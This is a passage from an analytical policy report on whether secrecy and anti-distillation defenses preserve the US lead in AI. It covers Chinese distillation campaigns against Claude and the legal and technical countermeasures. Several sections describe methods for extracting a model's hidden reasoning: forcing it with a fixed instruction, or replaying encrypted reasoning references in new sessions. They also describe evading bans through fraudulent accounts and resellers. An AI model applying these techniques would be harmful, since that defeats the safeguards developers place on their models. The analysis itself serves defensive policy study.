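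Reasoning models are the best test so far of how well secrecy can protect a research method. Aschenbrenner correctly expected reinforcement learning to be central to the next advance. But DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after o1-preview came out, and no public evidence shows that it stole the method. Tighter security at OpenAI might have prevented earlier leaks, if there were any, but it could not have hidden the idea after the release.

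Another objection is that compute matters more than secrets. Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. On their broad knowledge and reasoning test, the extra compute alone could account for all the improvement at the frontier. Epoch AI likewise doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because leaders copy from followers too.

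This evidence counts against the largest claims for secrecy, but it is less informative about whether secrecy could preserve a lead of a few months. The models that Mertens and colleagues studied date from before April 2025, so the data exclude most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Their method also assumes that each company's advantage stayed constant over the whole period. If a company had a valuable secret for six months before others found it, the analysis would attribute most of the benefit to variation between models or to shared progress.

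Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be defended, since probably only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough. He cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging about staff but less reassuring about products, because an AI company sells its model to almost anyone, while a trading firm doesn't sell its competitors access to its strategy.

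The case for ranking secrets above weights has weakened, as Aschenbrenner expected. He warned in his essays that weights would become critical once a model could automate AI research, and by late 2026 models were doing a growing share of that work.

### What secrecy costs the leader

Aschenbrenner answers complaints about lost productivity by arguing that the country is better off with 90% of the speed and its secrets kept than with full speed and everything stolen. There are other possibilities, because followers don't get every method at once and need time to use the ones they get. A 10% slowdown, or 1.2 months a year, lengthens the lead only if secrecy slows the followers by more than that.

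The 10% figure is hypothetical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open research question, and notes that companies probably neglect this kind of security more than the security of weights. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights, because the restrictions affect conversations and documents as well as servers. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent. Teams that can't see each other's failed experiments may also repeat them.

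A company that publishes less while others continue loses little, since it can still read their work. If all the leading companies stop publishing, each loses access to the others' ideas. The resulting slowdown would be hard to notice, because no company could see what it had missed.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company's models are safe. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) discusses this problem for government testers. If testers share a company's proprietary information too widely, companies may stop trusting them. Leaked test results could also show competitors which research directions are promising. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable and therefore more useful.

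The conflict became public in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). *OpenAI fires 3 researchers over sensitive data sharing* (Radauskas, 2026) reports that the recipient was an AI safety nonprofit. RAND's second level of protection already includes a safe way for employees to report wrongdoing, but an internal channel doesn't give outside researchers the technical details they would need to check a company's claims.

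## Distillation: what a follower gains from a rival's outputs

A leader can secure its weights and keep its methods secret, but it has to show customers what its model writes. A follower that collects enough of this text can train its own model on it. People disagree about how much this improves the follower's model.

### From prompts to a trained student

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. A developer can do this with its own models, but a rival's API normally returns only the finished text. Epoch AI therefore considers "distillation" the wrong name for training on a rival's answers, though almost everyone uses it.

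The distiller begins by choosing prompts that exercise the skill it wants. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts produce a training set. Distillers also take prompts from real work. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations and programming sessions through Claude. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, turned public databases of software flaws into hacking exercises.

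Next, the distiller collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student little, while the reasoning contains every step. Leading developers usually hide the full reasoning and show a summary, so distillers try to get around this. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature of Anthropic's API, which returns a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that a conversation can continue later. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. One developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested different techniques in more than 12,000 requests, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

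The distiller filters errors, refusals and near-duplicates out of the collected text. Software can check much of the mathematics and code, and a model can judge the rest. Zhipu used Claude for this too. In ten days in June, it sent 770,609 exchanges through a process in which Claude cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had captured earlier.

The distiller then fine-tunes the student on the prompts and the teacher's cleaned answers, adjusting the student's weights until each answer becomes a likely continuation of its prompt. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

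A rival's model can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to a problem, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to give answers like those that scored well. This is useful for tasks that software can't check, such as explaining something clearly, and the distiller may need only a short score for each attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading US developers' industry body, describes several refinements in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A distiller can ask the teacher to explain its whole grading method, or give it a chain of reasoning to criticize and improve. It can also train a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and then train the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

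The AI researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes two common uses of distillation in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer may transfer one skill, such as programming, or use the stronger model throughout post-training to write answers, compare them and check results. The second use leaves no single distilled data set that someone could remove to measure its effect.

### What transfers badly

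A small student model can't hold all the information in a large teacher model. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a hard mathematics contest), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each word.

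| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but does little better than chance on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. GPQA's science questions require facts as well as reasoning, and a model with 1.5 billion weights can't store many facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distilled from its larger ones, also often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

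This limitation matters less to the companies that worry US officials most. Kimi K3 is far larger than any of these students and can store plenty of facts. But a large student still usually gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on huge amounts of text, and a few billion words of a rival's answers can't replace that.

Skills that a model acquires through large-scale trial and error are harder to distill. A student trained on a teacher's successful transcripts sees few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it gets little practice at recovering from them. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks strong reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A follower therefore still has to build practice environments and pay for the chips to run them.

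Distillation can make that practice more productive, though. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding success, so a model that never succeeds can't improve through it. A student that solves even one problem in 20 after fine-tuning can improve from there.

### The evidence on computing power

Epoch AI finds that models distilled from R1 reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than they would have needed without distillation. For their MATH scores, they needed at least a hundred times less. The gap between the two results suggests that neither measures the reduction for a model as a whole. The Qwen2.5 base models also predate the widespread use of reasoning training, so part of the measured gain came from teaching them to reason at length, which a follower could have done with its own reinforcement learning.

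Results across a wider range of tasks suggest a smaller gain. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the process that produced it, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models provide some indirect evidence. They run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Other tests show a larger difference between the two.

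The savings were in data for Olmo 3 and in model size for OpenAI, and neither converts exactly into compute. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can probably bring a company close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a company that cares about only a few narrow skills.

Distillation requires a modest amount of text. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1, or about 4 billion tokens at around 5,000 tokens each. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if its ten million or more exchanges averaged about 10,000 tokens each. Lambert, who suggested that average, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

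The 100 billion figure probably overstates the amount of useful text. In agent work, each request often repeats the whole conversation so far, so a long exchange may contain little new text. Even if only a tenth of MiniMax's tokens were useful, it would still have had more than twice what DeepSeek needed for the student models it trained from R1. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no scores.

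### Experiments with hidden reasoning

Two sets of experiments from the autumn of 2026 tested how much a distiller loses when it can't get the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI published one in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained students from the same base model on either the teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users normally see, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. Their advantage persisted after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

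Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of defenses stop too early. The tests end right after the student has learned from the teacher's text, but a real distiller would go on to reinforcement learning. When the team added that stage, students trained on data easily available from current APIs improved as much at reasoning as students trained on the full hidden reasoning. The team concludes that a defense probably fails if it reveals enough for a distiller to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

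The results are compatible. OpenAI's second group learned from the summaries as they were, while a determined distiller could have another model expand each summary into plausible reasoning. The tasks also differed, and OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, so longer training might have closed the gap. Javaheri and colleagues' setup seems more realistic for a follower with enough chips for a long run of reinforcement learning. A follower short of chips would be hurt more by not having the exact reasoning.

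Neither experiment measures the multiplier *k* needed to convert the gains from distillation into months, because both compare better distilled data with worse. Measuring *k* would require comparing a frontier-sized model trained on a rival's outputs with an otherwise identical model that wasn't.

### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, in February, June and September 2026. The table gives the February and September figures. The daily averages use the September figures and count May to July as 92 days.

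| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
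| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |

All the counts are minimums, and they cover periods of such different lengths that ranking the companies by total is misleading. DeepSeek's rate of traffic was over three times Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large. It now seems that either DeepSeek's February figure, which made it look like a minor offender, captured little of what the company was capable of, or its campaign grew enormously in a few months.

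The June disclosure concerned only Alibaba. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with the company, who used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures can't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Anthropic says the harvested reasoning helped train three generations of Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7.

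Developers can also get Claude's answers indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Besides running its campaign through fraudulent accounts, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' prompts and the models' responses. Counts of requests from a developer's own accounts don't include this data.

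The counts can also overstate how much training text a developer collected. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most of them were for cleaning text Zhipu already had. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from selected users of programming tools.

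Because of this forwarding, someone who tested a Kimi or DeepSeek model through its developer's own servers may sometimes have been testing Claude, which could make the measured lead inaccurate. Nobody has shown that this affected a published benchmark, and evaluators can rule it out by running the open weights on their own machines.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Collecting outputs therefore adds very little delay, and most of the remaining lag comes from training.

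The strongest official claim comes from a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development, and say it significantly shortened development times and reduced costs. They don't say by how much, or how they know that the companies' other work mattered less.

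The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 can't be right as printed. The agencies say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the first R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the entries but not the dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately reported distillation by DeepSeek, so the error doesn't show that it was invented. But it does make the advisory a poor basis for deciding which teacher contributed to which student.

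DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations against them when TechInformed reported the story. In September, China's commerce ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry's legal point is stronger than its factual one, because a general denial does not answer Anthropic's specific description of accounts, dates and techniques.

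### Where Kimi K3's abilities came from

Six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the charge in September, saying that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

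Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, is the most prominent skeptic. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), written within days of the announcement, he argued that distillation contributed at most "to a relatively small degree". In his view, Moonshot built K3 the way US companies build their models, by improving its data, algorithms, network design and practice environments together. He cites Moonshot's own figure of a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over its previous model, K2. The gain came partly from changes to how information flows through the network and partly from a design in which only 16 of 896 specialized components work on each word. He also notes that having fewer customers to serve leaves Chinese companies with more chips free for training.

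This is good evidence that Moonshot has strong engineers, but weaker evidence that distillation mattered little, because a company with strong engineers can also distill a rival's model. Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure also includes "refined training and data recipes", and the data could include a rival's answers. Copied training text would be harder to detect in K3's published weights than a copied network design.

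Those who take the opposite view mostly argue from the general pattern. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, wrote in June that distillation and related practices give China a reliable way to remain "an even faster follower". An article in the law and policy journal Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. It cites what OpenAI told Congress about DeepSeek employees who got around OpenAI's access restrictions. Neither claim is much evidence about K3, and CNAS made its claim before K3 existed.

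The dates make it less likely that Fable 5 was K3's main teacher. Anthropic released it only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and pre-training a model of that size takes much longer. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that five weeks is long enough to collect answers and use them in late post-training, but not to build a model around them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports don't clearly support the charge either. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its Mythos-class models, an attempt on Fable that Zhipu abandoned. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI dates the earliest activity it saw in another campaign to the first week of July, probably too late to have shaped K3 much. OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass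 used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence.

Older models are more plausible teachers for K3. Most of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges between May and July were with Claude's Opus models, and some must have come early enough to use in K3. Moonshot's earlier campaign had targeted programming, data analysis and tool use. K3 is strong in programming and agent work and weak in difficult mathematics. We would expect this pattern if distillation had helped, but also if Moonshot had prioritized programming and agent work.

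The most convincing account lies between the two camps. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that K3's pre-training was further behind the frontier than its post-training, which fits both Lambert's point about engineering and Anthropic's traffic logs. If so, distillation contributed little to K3's pre-training and more to its post-training.

### What evidence would settle it

Moonshot's training records would be the most direct evidence, because they would show what share of K3's post-training text came from Claude or GPT and whether the company had tested versions without it. Developers routinely run such comparisons to decide which data to keep, so Moonshot may well know how much that text helped, but it has little reason to publish the result.

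Outsiders could measure the effect of distillation by post-training an open base model of roughly K3's size in two equally long runs, one with a large set of a rival's answers and one without. Both runs should include extensive reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that early differences can disappear. If the version without the answers soon caught up, distillation would be mostly a way to save money.

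Another approach is to look for traces of the teacher in the student's writing. Epoch AI describes analyses that compare the words and phrases different models overuse, and these suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's at some point. Similar hints suggest that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's. Such evidence calls for caution because a model can also pick up another's habits from the AI-written text that now fills the web. Even a clear trace would identify the teacher without showing how much the student learned from it.

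The best evidence of how much distillation helps followers may come from the leaders' own defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the data distillers collect has fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. If that holds and other US companies achieve something similar, Chinese models trained in 2027 will have had far less help. A widening lead would then suggest that distillation had mattered, particularly if the followers lost the most ground in the skills they had targeted through distillation. Stricter chip controls could also widen the lead, so changes in particular skills would be more informative than the change in the overall lead.

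### The gain in months

The formula for a single gain converts Epoch AI's "several times" into a rough range of months. With *G* = 15 as before, a twofold saving is worth 3.1 months and a threefold saving is worth 4.9. Olmo 3's sixfold upper bound would be worth 7.9 months.

The upper half of that range is doubtful for a follower near the frontier. Most of the evidence comes from small students learning from much larger teachers, so the students had a lot to gain. A Chinese developer whose own work would leave it eight months behind can gain at most eight months. If it also needs two months after a teacher's release to collect answers and retrain, it can gain at most six, whatever the value of *k*. A gain of three to five months seems the most defensible conversion, or lower if Lambert's view of K3 is right.

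This gain doesn't necessarily grow from year to year. A follower that distilled the newest available teacher for every model, saving two-thirds of the compute each time, would stay about five months closer to the leader than it would be alone. If it permanently lost access, its lag would grow by about five months as its collected answers went out of date, but the lost access would add no further lag after that. Counting those five months again every year would exaggerate what the leader gains by cutting the follower off.

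This calculation doesn't cover everything the campaigns provided. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and practice environments and to research new network designs. Such help could speed up a company's later work even if the company never trained on Claude's answers again.

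## Access restrictions and terms of service as defenses against distillation

If distillation brings a follower three to five months closer to the leader, the leader can regain at most that much time by keeping its models' outputs from rivals while still selling them to everyone else. The available defenses range from a contract clause, which costs almost nothing, to never releasing the model, which forgoes all the revenue it would have earned.

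### Contract terms and lawsuits

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not resell access without approval or help anyone else break these rules. With some exceptions, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services".

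Such clauses probably deter companies with a reputation and assets in the United States, but they didn't deter the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. They are useful mainly because they let a company close accounts quickly. Anthropic can suspend any customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, without going to court.

Anthropic would recover little money from a breach-of-contract claim. Its terms exclude lost profits, probably its largest loss from distillation, and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A distiller that had paid $5 million in that period would owe at most $5 million. Anthropic might persuade an arbitrator not to apply the limit to a customer who opened accounts under false names.

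Copyright offers even less protection. Anthropic's terms give ownership of outputs to customers who comply with the terms. A distiller doesn't comply, so Anthropic could argue that it kept the rights to those outputs, but they may not be copyrightable, because US law requires a human author and a model wrote the text. US developers also defend their own training on copyrighted books and articles as lawful, which would make it awkward to sue a rival for training on Claude's answers.

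A trade secret claim is more promising but uncertain. Toner suggests that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. That would be easier to argue for reasoning that the company encrypts than for answers that every customer can see. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that federal computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against large, coordinated campaigns with links to a state.

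Even a company that won its case would have to collect any damages in China, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce US judgments. An award from the arbitration that Anthropic's terms require might be easier to enforce, because China has joined the international convention on arbitration awards, but a Chinese court can refuse an award that it considers contrary to public policy. To win, the company would have to prove who was behind accounts opened in other people's names. A developer that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the terms. By the time a case ended, the follower would probably have trained several more models.

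### Bans by country and owner

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) puts the cost to Anthropic in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue. Some of the lost customers must have been businesses that never distilled anything.

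An ownership ban stops companies that buy under their own names, but others can go through a reseller. US security agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", services that pass a customer's requests to a US model and send back the answers, so that the developer can't see who is asking. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced each account that Anthropic closed.

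SCSP points out that using a transfer station doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. Many customers presumably just want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The ban may therefore be partly counterproductive, because it creates a large market of ordinary users among whom distillers are hard to find.

The ban has worked poorly so far. Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges began about eight months after Anthropic tightened its ownership rule, and more than two months after Anthropic publicly accused three other Chinese developers of distilling its models.

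### Identity checks and rate limits

Anthropic's terms require customers to help verify their identity when asked. By February 2026 the company had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Paperwork also burdens these customers most, since a student or a new company has few records to show. A check at sign-up does not stop a genuine customer from later sharing or reselling the account. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes Chinese developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams.

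Rate limits cap how much each account can collect, so they work best when accounts are scarce. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Alibaba's peak traffic of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account therefore averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a programmer running several AI agents could plausibly match.

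A rate limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would ruin the product for ordinary customers. Even if Anthropic allowed each account only ten requests a day, 3,500 accounts could collect 800,000 answers in 23 days. DeepSeek used that many to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic instead tightens the limits only for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. This spares most customers, but it requires the company to recognize the attempts.

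### Detecting campaigns and sharing signals

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses. Developers therefore look for patterns across many accounts, such as repetitive prompts aimed at one skill, synchronized timing and shared payment methods. The security agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start.

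Anthropic can now detect some distillation quickly. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the company has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began. If each account lasted two hours and sent requests at a rate of 860 a day, it would collect about 70 answers, and a distiller would need more than 11,000 accounts to collect 800,000. That would be expensive but possible, since the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 accounts.

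Detecting a distillation campaign early may not stop its effects. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release, so a defense added a few weeks after a release may come too late.

Companies can detect more distillation by sharing information, because a reseller that spreads its requests over several developers and cloud providers may look unremarkable to each of them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that industry partners who had seen the same actors confirmed some of its attributions. But Toner reports that companies' lawyers advise them to limit this cooperation for fear of antitrust liability, and recommends that the Justice Department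 issue guidance stating that joint defense against distillation is allowed.

Sharing also matters because distillers can switch to another company's models. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one. If distillers blocked by Anthropic move to an equally good model from OpenAI or Google, Anthropic protects its own product but the national lead barely changes.

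### Hiding the reasoning

Distillers got Claude to print its hidden reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted form, by changing earlier parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error unless the instructions and messages before a piece of reasoning are the ones that produced it. This check applies to all accounts on the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a distiller can't simply move the reasoning it has collected to a new account after a ban.

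These rules also affect honest developers, who may now have to rewrite the many programs that shorten or edit long conversations to save money. A program that discards the reasoning instead will keep working, but Claude may have to generate much more text. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for customers and outside researchers to check how a model reached its answer.

Anthropic added a filter to block attempts to extract reasoning and says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers also pay for legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks.

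Anthropic reports that harvested data fell by 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that figure counts reasoning tokens but not ordinary answers. It also covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects.

Anthropic also tested how much a distiller loses without access to the full reasoning. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much protection this represents depends on the student's score before training. If it was 60%, training on summaries still achieved more than half of the improvement from full reasoning. If it was 70%, training on summaries achieved only about a sixth. Javaheri and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning can close such gaps, which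 is a further reason for caution.

### Altering or marking the answers

A developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers. The security agencies recommend in their advisory that companies "subtly alter responses" to make distillation less useful. A subtle change is less likely than a ban to prompt the distiller to open a new account. But careful distillers test the quality of the answers they collect, and according to the advisory, Chinese companies have sophisticated methods for detecting such countermeasures.

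Anthropic had tried hidden changes to answers and abandoned them three months earlier. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that the company apologized in June for safeguards in Fable 5 that could change an answer without the user's knowledge. For a legitimate researcher, a secretly weakened answer is worse than a refusal because it can corrupt an experiment unnoticed. Anthropic now openly sends suspicious requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This is fairer to users, but distillers can still train on answers from a capable model, released only 12 days before Fable 5.

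Marking a model's outputs could help prove who copied whom, but it wouldn't prevent the copying. A developer can make its model use certain words slightly more often, in a pattern that only the developer knows, and a student model trained on enough of the text may pick up the same pattern. A distiller could weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the text.

### Why blocking most of the traffic may not be enough

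Even a large reduction in harvested data may leave enough to train on. If a distiller needs *N* tokens, could collect *R* a day without defenses, and defenses block a fraction *p* of that, collection takes N / (R(1 − p)) days. The table illustrates this for 4 billion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek used to distill R1. It assumes each exchange yields 1,000 tokens of useful text and uses the average daily traffic that Anthropic reported for two companies in the summer of 2026.

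| Share of data blocked | At Alibaba's rate (1.6 million exchanges a day) | At Moonshot's rate (250,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 days | 16 days |
| 90% | 25 days | 5 months |
| 99% | 8 months | 4.4 years |

Blocking 90% of a distillation campaign as large as Alibaba's delays the distiller by about three weeks. Blocking 99% delays it by eight months, by which time the teacher model is no longer at the frontier. The last few percentage points therefore add more delay than the first 90, and the range Anthropic reports runs from a minor delay to nearly full protection.

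A distiller could respond by sending more requests or choosing prompts more carefully. But DeepSeek used its 4 billion tokens to teach small student models to reason. A developer that wants many different skills in a very large model may need many more, which would help the defender.

API defenses also cannot stop followers from using answers they have already collected or the AI-written text and code that people publish all over the internet. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers the purchase of other people's conversations harder to stop than direct campaigns. However, old answers help followers less with each new generation of better models.

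### Holding the model back

Resellers can't sell access to a model that the public can't use, and a company with a short list of customers can vet each one and monitor its use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a roughly equal model, to the public.

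In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) proposes that the US government deliberately arrange such delays. Defense Department staff inside AI companies would identify important advances months ahead, and the military would have exclusive use of them for a period before public release. A June 2026 executive order already provides for voluntary government access up to 30 days before release. Elbaum proposes going further and paying companies an "overmatch premium" for the revenue they give up.

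Elbaum concedes that a rival could begin harvesting answers within days of the eventual release, and MiniMax's switch supports this. But delaying the release also delays the harvesting. Each month of delay preserves at most one month of lead, and the total can't exceed what distillation contributes. The gain is smaller if something else is holding the follower back. A company that needs four more months to finish its own pre-training loses little time if its preferred teacher model is released two months late.

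A delay by one company also lasts only until another sells an equally good model. GPT-5.5 went on sale sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement, so a follower that wanted to learn hacking skills didn't have to wait for Fable 5.

A later Chinese model suggests how long the protection lasted. In September, a US developer found that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cited this finding in a joint report of November 20 and concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The finding is thin evidence of a shrinking lead, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, which makes the gap at least six months,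 well within the usual range. If withholding the model lengthened the lead in this skill, it didn't do so by enough to stand out. Anthropic says Zhipu gave its model these hacking skills by distilling leading US models.

Holding back a model is expensive. Elbaum puts the release cycle for frontier models at four to six months, so a model delayed by two months loses a third to a half of its time as the company's best product if its successor stays on schedule. Because revenue pays for the chips that the next model needs, the delay can slow research indirectly, whereas working on an isolated network might slow it directly. During the delay, honest customers can't use the model and outside researchers can't test it.

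Never releasing a model completely prevents outsiders from distilling it, but the company gives up all revenue from selling access. This tradeoff may become more attractive as companies use their best models to speed up their own research, because an unreleased model would still be valuable to them. Its weights would still be a target for theft.

### What Washington has done

The main bill aimed at distillers is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House on April 15. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess "model extraction attacks", publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. It had not become law by mid-November,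 when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad and relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Anthropic, for example, can change its terms with 30 days' notice, so a law that relies on such terms could let private companies decide what the government punishes, including some research that is now only a breach of contract.

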